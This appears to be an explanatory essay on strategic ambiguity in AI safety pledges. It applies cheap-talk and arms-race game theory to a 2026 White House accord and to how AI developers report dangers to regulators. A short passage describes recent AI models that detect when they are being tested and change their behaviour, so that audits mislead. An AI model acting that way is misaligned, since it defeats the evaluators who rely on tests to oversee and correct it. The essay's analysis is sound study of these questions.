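# Strategic ambiguity in AI commitments and its effect on cooperation

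## What makes a commitment vague, and why it matters for cooperation

Strategic ambiguity is wording or silence that an author deliberately leaves unclear, expecting to benefit. The term comes from foreign policy. The United States has for decades declined to commit itself on whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, hoping to deter a Chinese invasion without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence now make promises about safety, and many of these leave open what would trigger them, what the promiser would then have to do, by when, and who would check. This can help rivals agree on a text, but it can also leave each unable to tell whether the other is keeping its word.

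A pledge from September 2026 shows how much one sentence can leave open. At the White House, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed a voluntary accord on frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that each company undertook to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. The monitoring was to continue through training and deployment, cover "areas like" cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.

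### Five elements of a commitment

A commitment can specify five elements or leave any of them open, and the more fully it specifies them, the more precise it is. The right-hand column below shows an invented version of the same pledge that specifies all five.

| Element | What it settles | An exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act | The chief safety officer of each signatory |
| Trigger | Which event or measurement brings the commitment into force | Any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
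| Action | What the actor must then do | Run a named set of hacking tests weekly, and stop training if the model passes them |
| Date | By when | From 1 January 2027 |
| Check | How others find out whether it happened | An auditor whom the government picks publishes the results each quarter |

The real sentence is clearest about the actor, since the signatories are known. Its trigger is vaguer, because every model goes through training and deployment, and the sentence gives no model size or level of capability at which the commitment applies. The action is vaguer still, because "robust" has no measure, "areas like" leaves the list of dangers open, and a company can monitor a model faithfully and carry on regardless of what it finds. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) sets out neighbouring clauses, which add that companies will remedy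 any "issues", again without defining the term.

The companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what is intended, so one that sets itself a weak control can pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so has a commercial interest in a strict answer, but the gap is real. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out some of what a promised audit has to settle: whether it covers the model, the system around it or the company's governance; whether insiders, outsiders or a mixture carry it out; how often it happens; and what sensitive information the auditors can see. The accord's clause on auditors specifies only who carries out the audit and leaves the rest to the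 companies.

The September text had no dates. The companies supplied some on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's wording. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards" for its controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which each company "will aim to" have meet by the same January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies therefore made the timing much more precise but hardly clarified the action, because each company still writes its own minimum standards.

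### Vagueness and its neighbours

Whether a promise is vague is a separate question from whether it is binding, though people often confuse the two. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gave the standard reason for separating them, describing international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far rules legally bind states. Precision is how far rules define, without ambiguity, the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how far states give third parties authority over the rules, for instance to interpret them or settle disputes. Each can be high or low independently of the other two, giving eight combinations.

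Some commitments are precise but not binding, and others are binding but vague. The accord's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is fairly precise but binds nobody. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty legally obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", but after decades of argument it is still not settled which date that means. From here on, "bindingness" is slightly wider than obligation and covers any legal or agreed penalty for a breach, such as a sum forfeited under a contract.

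Secrecy also differs from vagueness, because it hides a fact that exists. A company may keep an exact danger threshold in an internal file, and publishing the file would end the uncertainty. But if nobody inside the company has decided what "robust" means, publishing its files would not make the promise clearer. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a related distinction. COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. A reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Some recent AI models, however, detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training logs does not resolve the problem. Rost rated the six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.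 If it holds, a company could specify all five elements, publish everything and still leave outsiders unsure, because the tests used to check the commitment may mislead them.

A promise can be conditional and still exact, as in "If the model passes test T, we will not release it before safeguard S works." Many companies make promises like this in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on testing their most capable models and limiting their use or development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model-testing organisation METR, lists as a common element the commitment to stop deploying a model, or to halt its development, if "capabilities of concern" emerge before the company has protections ready. Such a commitment is only as precise as its condition, because a reader who can't tell whether the condition has been met doesn't know whether the commitment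 applies yet.

Strategic ambiguity is hardest to distinguish from honest uncertainty. If researchers do not know which test score marks a dangerous model, a developer who names one is guessing, and a falsely precise threshold may do more damage than a vague phrase. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said on the day of the signing that "how we address those risks is still under discussion". But someone writing a commitment without knowing the answer can still say what is unknown, name the person who will decide, and set a date to review it. The signatories did part of this by agreeing to meet regularly and update their standards.

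Ignorance about dangerous capabilities cannot explain why the September text lacked a date for hiring an auditor, because the companies set one about nine weeks later without needing any new discovery. The omission still may not have been strategic. The six companies could have left the same gap because they were in a hurry or had not yet consulted their own lawyers. Outsiders can usually establish that a text is vague, but they can only make an informed guess about why.

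### Promises, threats and disclosures

Ambiguity affects promises, threats and disclosures differently. A promise concerns something the speaker will do that the listener wants, and a threat concerns something the listener does not want, usually to be done if the listener fails to comply. A disclosure reports a fact about the present or the past. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a promise is a burden to its maker when it succeeds, because the maker then has to deliver, while a threat is a burden when it fails. The maker of a promise is therefore always tempted to deliver the least that the words allow, so a careful listener plans on the weakest reading.

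When a threat is vague, a careful listener may instead plan on the strongest reading. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's AI task force told companies in October 2026 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The statement defines neither the failure nor the penalty. A nervous company might avoid anything that could count as a failure, which is more restraint than an exact rule would have produced. A bolder one might conclude that the government would have named a penalty if it had a real one in mind, and test what the government will tolerate.

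The task force also told companies to report incidents. If that requirement is vague, a company's silence is harder to interpret. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that what a signal conveys depends as much on the messages a sender did not send as on those it did. If a rule specifies exactly which incidents a company must report, and the company obeys it, a month without reports means that no such incidents occurred. Under a vague rule, it could also mean that the company judged an incident too minor to report.

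### Who reads an AI pledge

A company speaks to several audiences at once, and each can read the same words differently. Rosenstock makes this point about AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, and it applies to investors too. A phrase like "robust internal controls" can satisfy several of these audiences for incompatible reasons. A government that would rather not legislate can cite a pledge as a reason to wait, and Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the signing. Members of the public mostly learn that a promise exists. Employees can compare the words with what they see at work. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that warnings from OpenAI staff about the security of its models went unheeded months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That hack set off the latest push for safety measures. Investors look for legal risk. Anthropic's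 prospectus for its first public sale of shares warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and an exact promise would give a plaintiff a standard to sue on.

The accord's signatories wrote that their controls would give confidence to each company, its customers and the public. That list omits rival developers and foreign governments. Their beliefs matter most for cooperation, because a developer's decision to slow down depends on whether it expects its rival to do the same.

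### Two games

A two-player game can model that decision. Each developer chooses either to hold back, which means delaying a stronger model until safety work catches up, or to race. The table below shows one developer's payoffs, and the other developer faces the same table. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters most.

| This developer's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
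|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 |

In both games, mutual restraint (4 each) is better than a mutual race (2 each), and holding back alone is the worst outcome. The games differ only in the reward for racing while the other player holds back.

When that reward is 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to catch a hare alone. Let *p* be one developer's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Holding back then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 2/3. At a confidence of 60%, a developer expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 80%, the figures are 3.2 and 2.8, so it holds back. A promise can therefore work without any threat of punishment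 if it raises the other side's confidence above the threshold. A vague promise fails if it raises confidence from 50% to only 60% when an exact one would have raised it to 80%. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone yielded −4 instead of 0, a developer would need to be more than 6/7 sure that the other would hold back.

When racing alone yields 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now yields 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, which is always 2 more than the 4*p* from holding back. A developer therefore does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back. In a single round, a promise alone doesn't change this, however exact it is, but a penalty can. If a developer that races while the other holds back loses 3, its reward falls from 6 to 3, and the game becomes the stag hunt. But someone must first show that the developer broke its promise,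 so the promise has to specify an action and a way to check it.

Analysts disagree about which game AI development resembles because they disagree about the factors behind that one number, including the size of the prize. On the day he signed the accord, Trump described the contest with China as one with a winner, a loser and no "second place", which implies a very high reward for racing alone. He added, about cooperating with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Taken literally, that fits neither game, because a leader who prefers an open race to mutual restraint would not slow down even if the rival's promise were perfect. Someone who expects competitors to copy any breakthrough within months would put the prize much lower.

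The other part concerns who is harmed when something goes wrong. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that the public suffers the consequences of frontier developers' unsafe decisions. If so, the racer keeps the gains while others bear the losses, and a payoff of 6 looks about right. If the most likely disaster is a developer losing control of its own system, the racer suffers too and its payoff drops towards 3. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. A company that stops while its rivals carry on acts as if racing alone were not worth 6 to it, though fear of lawsuits would also lead it to stop.

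Rosenstock describes AI development as a problem in which even well-meaning companies would lose too much by adopting better practices, and suggests that signals of cooperative intent might stabilise cooperation that would otherwise be risky. With the payoffs above, a signal alone can do this in the stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The two developers may also be playing different games, because one may privately value a solo lead at 3 and the other at 6. The second developer has a strong incentive to claim that its value is 3, since it gets the largest payoff if its rival believes the claim and holds back.

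## Why messages between parties with different interests stay vague

If a developer has reason to claim a value of 3 whatever its real value is, it cannot expect its rival to simply believe the claim. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a claim. In their model, a sender knows a fact, called the state, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly affect either party's payoff, it binds no one, and the receiver cannot check it. Even if both knew the state, they would want different actions, and the gap between those actions is the sender's bias, *b*.

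Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states into a limited number of ranges, and the receiver learns only which range the true state falls in.

### A company reports to a regulator

Suppose a company has tested a new model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and has to choose how much caution to impose, on the same scale. The regulator wants caution to match danger. The company wants caution to be 0.1 lower than the danger, perhaps because it pays for any delay. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the caution imposed and the caution it wanted.

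If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model had a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the level of caution it wanted. A regulator who understood this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would report 0.4 instead, and so on. Exact reporting breaks down because, however the regulator interprets the figures, the company always gains by understating the danger slightly.

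The company's messages can still convey some information, because a large understatement may leave the model with less caution than even the company wants. Suppose there are only two messages, "lower" and "higher", and the company switches from one to the other when the danger reaches 0.7. If the regulator hears "lower", it knows that the danger is between 0 and 0.7 and imposes the midpoint, 0.35. If it hears "higher", it imposes 0.85. A company at exactly 0.7 wants caution of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits it equally. At 0.65 it wants 0.55, which is nearer to 0.35, so it sends "lower". At 0.8 it wants 0.7, which is nearer to 0.85, so it sends "higher".

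The same reasoning limits the number of ranges for any bias *b*. At each split, the company must want a level of caution exactly halfway between the two on offer, which requires each range to be 4*b* narrower than the one below it. If the top range has width *w*, the total width of *N* ranges is *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. Since the total must equal 1 and *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. With a bias of 0.05, the company can use three messages, with splits at about 0.53 and 0.87. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, and the regulator learns nothing.

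These are upper limits on how much information the company's messages can carry. There is always also an equilibrium in which they carry none, because the regulator has no reason to listen to a company that talks at random, and the company has no reason to be informative if the regulator ignores every message.

"Lower" covers seven-tenths of the scale and "higher" only three-tenths, so a reassurance from a company that wants less caution narrows the range of possible values much less than a warning does.

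Vagueness hurts the company too. The regulator's average loss is 0.083 with no information and 0.031 with two messages. The company's average loss is always higher than the regulator's by the square of the bias, here 0.01, so with two messages it is 0.041. If the company could bind itself to report the exact truth, the regulator's loss would fall to zero and the company's to 0.01. So before the company knows its test results, it would benefit from having a way to prove what it reports, but after a bad result it may prefer not to have one.

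### Exact figures can carry coarse information

Requiring companies to report a figure to two decimal places would not make their reports more informative as long as the company and the regulator want different things and the regulator can't check the figure. A company whose model has a danger level below 0.7 could pick any number below 0.7 at random, and one whose model is above 0.7 could do the same with the higher numbers. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out that a code of this kind produces the same outcomes as any other in the Crawford-Sobel model. If the regulator receives "0.43" and understands the situation, it learns only that the danger is below 0.7.

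Under the September accord, each company writes its own minimum standards. Even if a company attached a number to every standard, outsiders would still have to ask why it chose that number. Rosenstock similarly argues that, for AI developers in general, a declared commitment to ethical conduct signals ethical intent only if the companies that make it behave differently from those that don't. Signals that are easy to send rarely meet that test, but a company that sends more demanding ones may not survive against its competitors.

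The outcome is very different if the regulator can check what companies say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, senders tend to end up disclosing what they know. The company with the safest AI model publishes its result to distinguish itself. The company with the next safest then has the best result among those still silent, so it publishes too, and before long the regulator can treat silence as bad news. A company with a poor result therefore has an obvious reason to make a vague but truthful statement instead of staying silent. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) describes an experiment built around the observation that people often deliver unfavourable news in vague terms.

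In a middle case, lying is possible but carries a penalty, such as a fine or a bad conscience. Blume and colleagues report that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani found the receiver can then work out the state exactly if the scale has no end points. Senders still distort their reports, but by a predictable amount, so the receiver can correct for it. A penalty for false statements could therefore make a regulator well informed even if companies kept distorting their reports.

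### Blurred words and lost messages

A range with known edges is coarse, but a vague word in ordinary speech also has blurred edges. Nobody can name the height at which a man becomes tall. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, asks why languages contain such words, and the abstract reads "I don't know." Lipman argues, in work first written in 1999, that people who want the same thing would do at least as well using words with sharp edges. Under the definition used in this argument, a word is vague if speakers choose partly at random whether to apply it. *Explaining vague language* (2024) argues that this definition fails to capture what vagueness is. Lim and Wu (2023), in *Vague language and context dependence*, extend the definition to words whose use shifts with context, and find that this broader kind of vagueness does arise in optimal communication.

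The case for vagueness is stronger when interests differ. Blume and colleagues trace the argument to a 1991 example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a player sends messages by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. In a version with a company and a government, the company has found a flaw in its model that is equally likely to be minor or serious. The table gives the company's payoff first and the government's second.

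| | No action | Extra tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaw | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Serious flaw | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, a company with a serious flaw will claim the flaw is minor, because its payoff is 1 if the government believes the claim and 0 if the government learns the truth and orders a halt. The government therefore ignores such claims and orders extra tests, which gives the government a payoff of 2 and the company an average payoff of 1.

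Now suppose that half of all reports are lost. The company reports a minor flaw and stays silent about a serious one. If a report arrives, the government takes no action. If nothing arrives, the chance of a serious flaw is two in three. At those odds, extra tests and a halt are equally good for the government, and it orders the tests. A company with a serious flaw no longer wants to lie, because silence yields 2 and a false report would yield 1.5 on average. The government's average rises to 2.25 and the company's to 1.5. Both gain because silence could now mean that a report was lost, so a company with a serious flaw can stay silent without provoking a halt.

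*Noisy talk* applies this to the Crawford-Sobel model. With a small probability, the receiver gets a random message instead of the one the sender chose, and cannot tell that this has happened. In the example with a bias of 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes three ranges possible, with splits at 0.68 and 0.96. The regulator responds to the three messages with caution of 0.34, 0.82 and 0.90. It would impose 0.98 if it were certain that the top message was genuine, but some of those messages are errors, so it imposes slightly less. This is closer to what the company wants, so the company becomes willing to separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

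Better sorting by the company would by itself cut the regulator's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Errors raise it to 0.0285, and the regulator's inability to recognise them raises it further to 0.0300. No impartial go-between could do better at that bias, but the net gain is under 3%. Blume and colleagues' formulas give the following figures for other biases.

| Company's bias | Most ranges without errors | Regulator's loss without errors | Best error rate | Regulator's loss at that rate |
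|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.1% | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.8% | 0.0300 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 10% | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 20% | 0.0800 |

Message errors help mainly when error-free messages would convey nothing. For any bias from 0.25 up to 0.5, every error rate allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides than error-free communication. Below 0.25, a small enough error rate helps at almost every bias, except at isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18. But halving the bias from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the regulator's loss by almost half, a larger reduction than any error rate can achieve.

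Two further conditions must hold. Errors must occur at random, outside the company's control, because a company that could choose which reports were lost would choose the inconvenient ones. The two sides must also settle on a suitable code, and a noisy channel has many equilibria, some worse than others. A company that writes a deliberately vague report meets neither condition. An independent body that both sides trusted to pass on findings with some deliberate imprecision might come closer.

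A sender's possible ignorance can have the same effect as a faulty channel. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1994 model by David Austen-Smith in which the sender may or may not know the state, and can report only if it does. A silent company might not have run the test. Because silence has this innocent explanation, as it does when reports can get lost, informative messages become possible at some levels of bias that would otherwise rule them out. AI developers' uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous could therefore make them more forthcoming, but only if the regulator can't tell which developers have investigated.

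### Choosing to be vague

*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) examines when a sender will add to the noise already in the channel. In the model, the receiver's reading of any message is usually close to what the sender meant, but varies around it in a bell curve. The sender can choose a message whose likely readings overlap heavily with those of another message, or one whose readings overlap very little with those of any other.

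In one of their examples, with the scale reversed to fit the company and its regulator, a model is safe with probability 3/4 and otherwise dangerous. The regulator wants a caution level of 0 for a safe model and 1 for a dangerous one, and the company wants 0.5 less in each case. Messages range from 0, the most reassuring, to 1, the most alarming, and the regulator's readings of them have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the informative equilibrium, a company with a safe model sends 0 and a company with a dangerous one sends 0.74. Sending 1 would identify the dangerous model more clearly, but the company sends a weaker warning so that the regulator will sometimes misread it.

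This shading is worse for the regulator than a blunt warning, but the company is not always willing to give one. Suppose that 90% of models are safe and the company's bias is 0.6, so it wants caution of 0.4 for a dangerous model. In a perfectly clear language, it could either admit the danger, which would bring caution of 1, or claim safety, which would bring 0. It would claim safety, and the regulator, knowing this, would ignore whatever it said and impose 0.1 on every model. In a language open to interpretation, the company can send a hedged warning that leads on average to an intermediate level of caution. It prefers this to being taken for safe, because even the company thinks 0.1 is too lax for a dangerous model, and the regulator learns something from the warning.

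Informative talk is possible only under fairly narrow conditions. When most models are safe, the company's bias must be smaller than the probability that a model is safe. When most models are dangerous, the bias must be below a half, and even that may not be enough. If the bias is small, the company speaks as clearly as it can. In the equilibria that Blume and Board class as stable, the sender becomes vaguer as the conflict of interest grows. A reader could therefore take a vague safety report as a clue that the company's interests differ widely from the reader's own, although the company might simply not know the answer.

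### What people do with vague messages

Laboratory subjects don't follow these models closely, and vague wording helps them for reasons that the models partly miss. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had 96 people play a two-person game for 21 rounds, with new partners each round. A leader learned whether a joint project had a low, intermediate or high value, each equally likely, and decided whether to contribute. A follower who didn't know the value saw the leader's choice before deciding too. Both players should contribute at the high value and neither should at the low value. The intermediate value made the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, while a lone contributor earned 30 and the partner 100.

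A leader facing the intermediate value therefore wants the follower to think the value may be high. One group of subjects could not send messages, a second had to name a single value, and a third could name one value, name several, or leave the message blank. Leaders in the second and third groups sent the following messages when the value was intermediate.

| Leader's message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages allowed |
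|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A false exact value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values, or a blank | – | 40% |

Allowing vague messages did not change how often people told the exact truth, but it cut outright lying by more than half. This fits the idea that people dislike lying and will avoid it if they can mislead in some other way.

Vagueness could hide an intermediate value from a rational follower only if leaders were equally vague when the value was high, but 76% of leaders with a high value contributed and said plainly that it was high. Followers should therefore have suspected that a vague message meant the value was intermediate. Yet when a leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", 71% of followers contributed too, compared with 87% after "high", a difference that was not statistically significant. When leaders could send only exact messages, followers responded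 much more differently to each one, with 84% contributing after "high" and 32.5% after "intermediate".

This did not reduce the players' combined earnings. They earned 87.3% of the possible total without messages, 85.7% with exact ones and 87.5% with vague ones available. But Serra-Garcia and colleagues had only four independent groups of players for each set of rules, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result also depended on followers trusting messages too readily, and on a game in which misleading the follower keeps the pair cooperating. A regulator who trusted a vague safety report as readily could end up with too little caution.

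In the second experiment the speaker had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Agranov and Schotter, in *Ignorance is bliss*, studied pairs of players who each had to choose between meeting at the Empire State Building and at the less famous AXA building, and earned nothing if they chose differently. An announcer, whose aim was to maximise the pair's total, knew a number *x* from 1 to 4 that set the payoffs. When *x* was 2, both players got 9 at either building. When it was 1 or 3, one of them did better at the first building and the other at the second. (A value of 4 made a different game with one best outcome, and the announcer had to keep it distinct.)

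Exact information made it harder for the players to meet. When a computer first announced the true value of x, both players went to the Empire State Building 81% of the time if it was 2, but only 33% of the time if it was 1 and 41% if it was 3. The building was no longer the obvious choice once they knew that it favoured one of them. When the computer announced only that "x is 1, 2 or 3", they met there 69% of the time over all rounds and 78% in the last five. Players could then expect equal payoffs on average, so they went back to choosing the building.

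Agranov and Schotter also tested a vaguer message, "x is low", without explaining where "low" ended. It succeeded 57% of the time in the first fifteen rounds and 74% in the last five, by which point the players had learned from experience what "low" covered. So the benefit came from the coarseness of the message, and the unclear boundary reduced success only until players learned where it was. Even coarse messages stopped helping when Agranov and Schotter changed the possible numbers slightly, so that the expected payoffs were no longer quite equal.

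Of the 34 human announcers whose strategies Agranov and Schotter could classify, 17 discovered for themselves the method of hiding the difference between some values. Their groups earned an average of 449 tokens, compared with 375 for the groups whose announcers revealed everything. Nine of the 17 had begun by telling the exact truth and switched after watching their players fail to meet. The announcers who kept telling the truth had mostly had better luck early on, so the groups with vaguer announcers probably didn't earn more only because they started with more capable players.

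*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022) reports an experiment in a third setting, closer to Crawford and Sobel's own. Communication improved when a biased sender could choose to send imprecise messages.

### More than one sender, more than one round

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the company sends a single message and is the regulator's only source of information, and the regulator knows the company's exact bias. Real regulators can often consult other sources. If several informed experts report on the same question and the range of possible states is wide enough, there are equilibria in which a policymaker learns nearly everything, because comparing the reports reveals distortions in them. An outside evaluator with full access to a model could provide one of these reports, as could the company's own engineers.

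Some AI companies may want just as much caution as the regulator does, but the regulator may not know which ones. Blume and colleagues describe work by Morgan and Stocken on a receiver with this problem. Applied to AI companies, the result implies that a developer who shares the regulator's aims can report high levels of danger exactly and be believed, since a developer who wanted less caution would have no reason to send the same report. The same developer can't credibly make an exact report of low danger, because both kinds of developer would want to send it.

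Longer conversations can help even without new evidence. Krishna and Morgan showed that both sides can do better if they first hold a meeting whose success depends partly on chance, and the sender then reveals more only if the meeting went well. A risk-averse sender reveals more in the first round because it cannot be sure of getting a second. None of these models includes reputation. A developer that reports to the same regulator every quarter has a reputation to lose, but it can lose it only if someone eventually finds out what the danger was.

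## Ambiguity about intentions and capabilities in a race

In the models so far, one side knew a fact and the other acted on it. In a race, both sides talk and act, and each most wants to know what the other is about to do. A statement like "We will slow down if you do" is cheap talk about the speaker's own next move.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) apply two tests to such a message in *Cheap Talk*. The message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what it said. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who is telling the truth would want to be believed. With the payoffs set out earlier, a promise to hold back fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does best by being believed and then racing. In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

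The promise to hold back is still not self-signalling, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it too would make the promise to encourage the rival to hold back. On Aumann's reasoning, a sensible rival learns nothing from the promise about what the developer will do, and ignores it.

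Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still have a considerable effect. One of their examples is close to the AI case. A firm tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both firms take this as an offer to restrict output until one of them cheats, both may profit from keeping to it. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer to gain one period's extra profit. The offer would become self-signalling if cheating led to something much worse than ordinary competition.

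### Promises in the laboratory

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona. In one version of the game, two players each earned 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. A player who cooperated alone got 10, and the partner got 80. In most sessions, one player first sent the other a written note saying which option he or she intended to choose.

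| Rules | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, note first and then the choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, no note | 16% |
| Stag hunt, choice first and then the note | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note first and then the choice | 2% |

Notes worked very well in the stag hunt, even though Aumann's objection applied to them. They failed in the prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of senders promised to cooperate and about one in ten of those did. The third row is a test of Farrell's remark that the objection is stronger when the sender has already acted. In that row, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

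Clark, Kay and Sefton had found less benefit from communication in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, where both players sent messages at once. Players announced the cooperative option 81% of the time but chose it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. They concluded that agreements are fragile when each side strictly prefers one particular move by the other. When Charness reran their payoffs with one-way notes, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs, so the payoffs alone don't explain the difference between the studies. Rival AI developers both make announcements, so the less encouraging result is the closer parallel. A developer's promise to slow down should also carry more weight if it comes before the developer has committed money and chips to its next training run.

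### How small doubts make a race certain

The players in these experiments could see each other's payoffs, but developers and governments mostly can't. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how much damage this can do. In its model, each of two countries knows its own financial, political and moral cost of arming, but not the other's. Almost every possible country, or "type", prefers mutual restraint to arming alone, but a few have costs so low that they would arm whatever the other did.

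The same structure can describe two developers deciding whether to race. Suppose each developer's cost of racing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A developer that holds back while the other races loses 12, one that races alone wins 0.01 minus its cost, and both get 0 if neither races. Only one developer in a thousand has a cost below 0.01 and will therefore race whatever the other does.

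But a developer with a slightly higher cost has to allow for that one in a thousand. A 0.1% chance of losing 12 is an expected loss of 0.012, so every developer with a cost below about 0.022 races too, and the share rises to 0.22%. Developers with somewhat higher costs must then allow for this larger group. After ten such steps 2.6% of developers race, after twenty 18%, after twenty-five 46%, and after thirty all of them. All of this happens in the reasoning of two developers who would both rather hold back, and neither has to do anything alarming to cause it.

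Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of types whose cost of racing is below *c*, and *d* the loss from holding back while the other side races. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, however rare the determined racers are. If low costs are uncommon enough, the spiral can stop partway. It can't start if everyone knows that one side's cost is high enough, so a single country or company could prevent it by proving its reluctance to race.

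Baliga and Sjöström show that when proof is unavailable, costless messages can achieve much of what proof would. The obvious code, in which the tougher types admit to being hawks and the rest call themselves doves, leaves the race certain, but a stranger code works. The figures below come from solving their equations for the example above.

| Type | Cost of racing | Share | Message | What it then does |
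|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.62 | 6% | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | 0.62 to 0.77 | 1.5% | Hawk | Holds back only if the other also said "hawk" |
| Normal | Above 0.77 | 92% | Dove | Holds back only if the other also said "dove" |

Both developers now hold back in 85% of cases, and both race in about 3%. In the remaining 12% or so, a very tough developer races alone against a normal one that trusted it. As the number of determined racers approaches zero, so does the chance of any race.

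Each type has its own reason for its message. A very tough developer is going to race and wants its rival not to. A normal developer does not want to provoke anyone. A fairly tough developer most wants to match its rival's action. By saying "hawk" it learns exactly what that action will be, but it then has to race with every rival that says "dove".

Both the most peaceful and the most dangerous developers therefore send the message "dove", whereas each message in Crawford and Sobel's model comes from a single unbroken range of types. The spiral requires each kind of developer to fear a slightly tougher kind, so it breaks once the fairly tough have identified themselves and are no longer among the doves. The very tough remain among them, because they would avoid any wording that exposed them. A conciliatory statement about AI could therefore make a race much less likely without helping anyone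 tell a sincere rival from an insincere one.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each kind of speaker. Britain in 1912 was a sincere dove, Hitler was an insincere one when he signed a naval accord in 1935, and Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk before he concluded arms control treaties with the Soviet Union. Leaders are easier to sort this way in hindsight than at the time. The model also has less helpful equilibria, including one in which mutual restraint happens only about half the time.

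All of this depends on determined racers being rare. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. Conciliatory messages change nothing if most governments have these preferences.

### Hiding a capability instead of acquiring one

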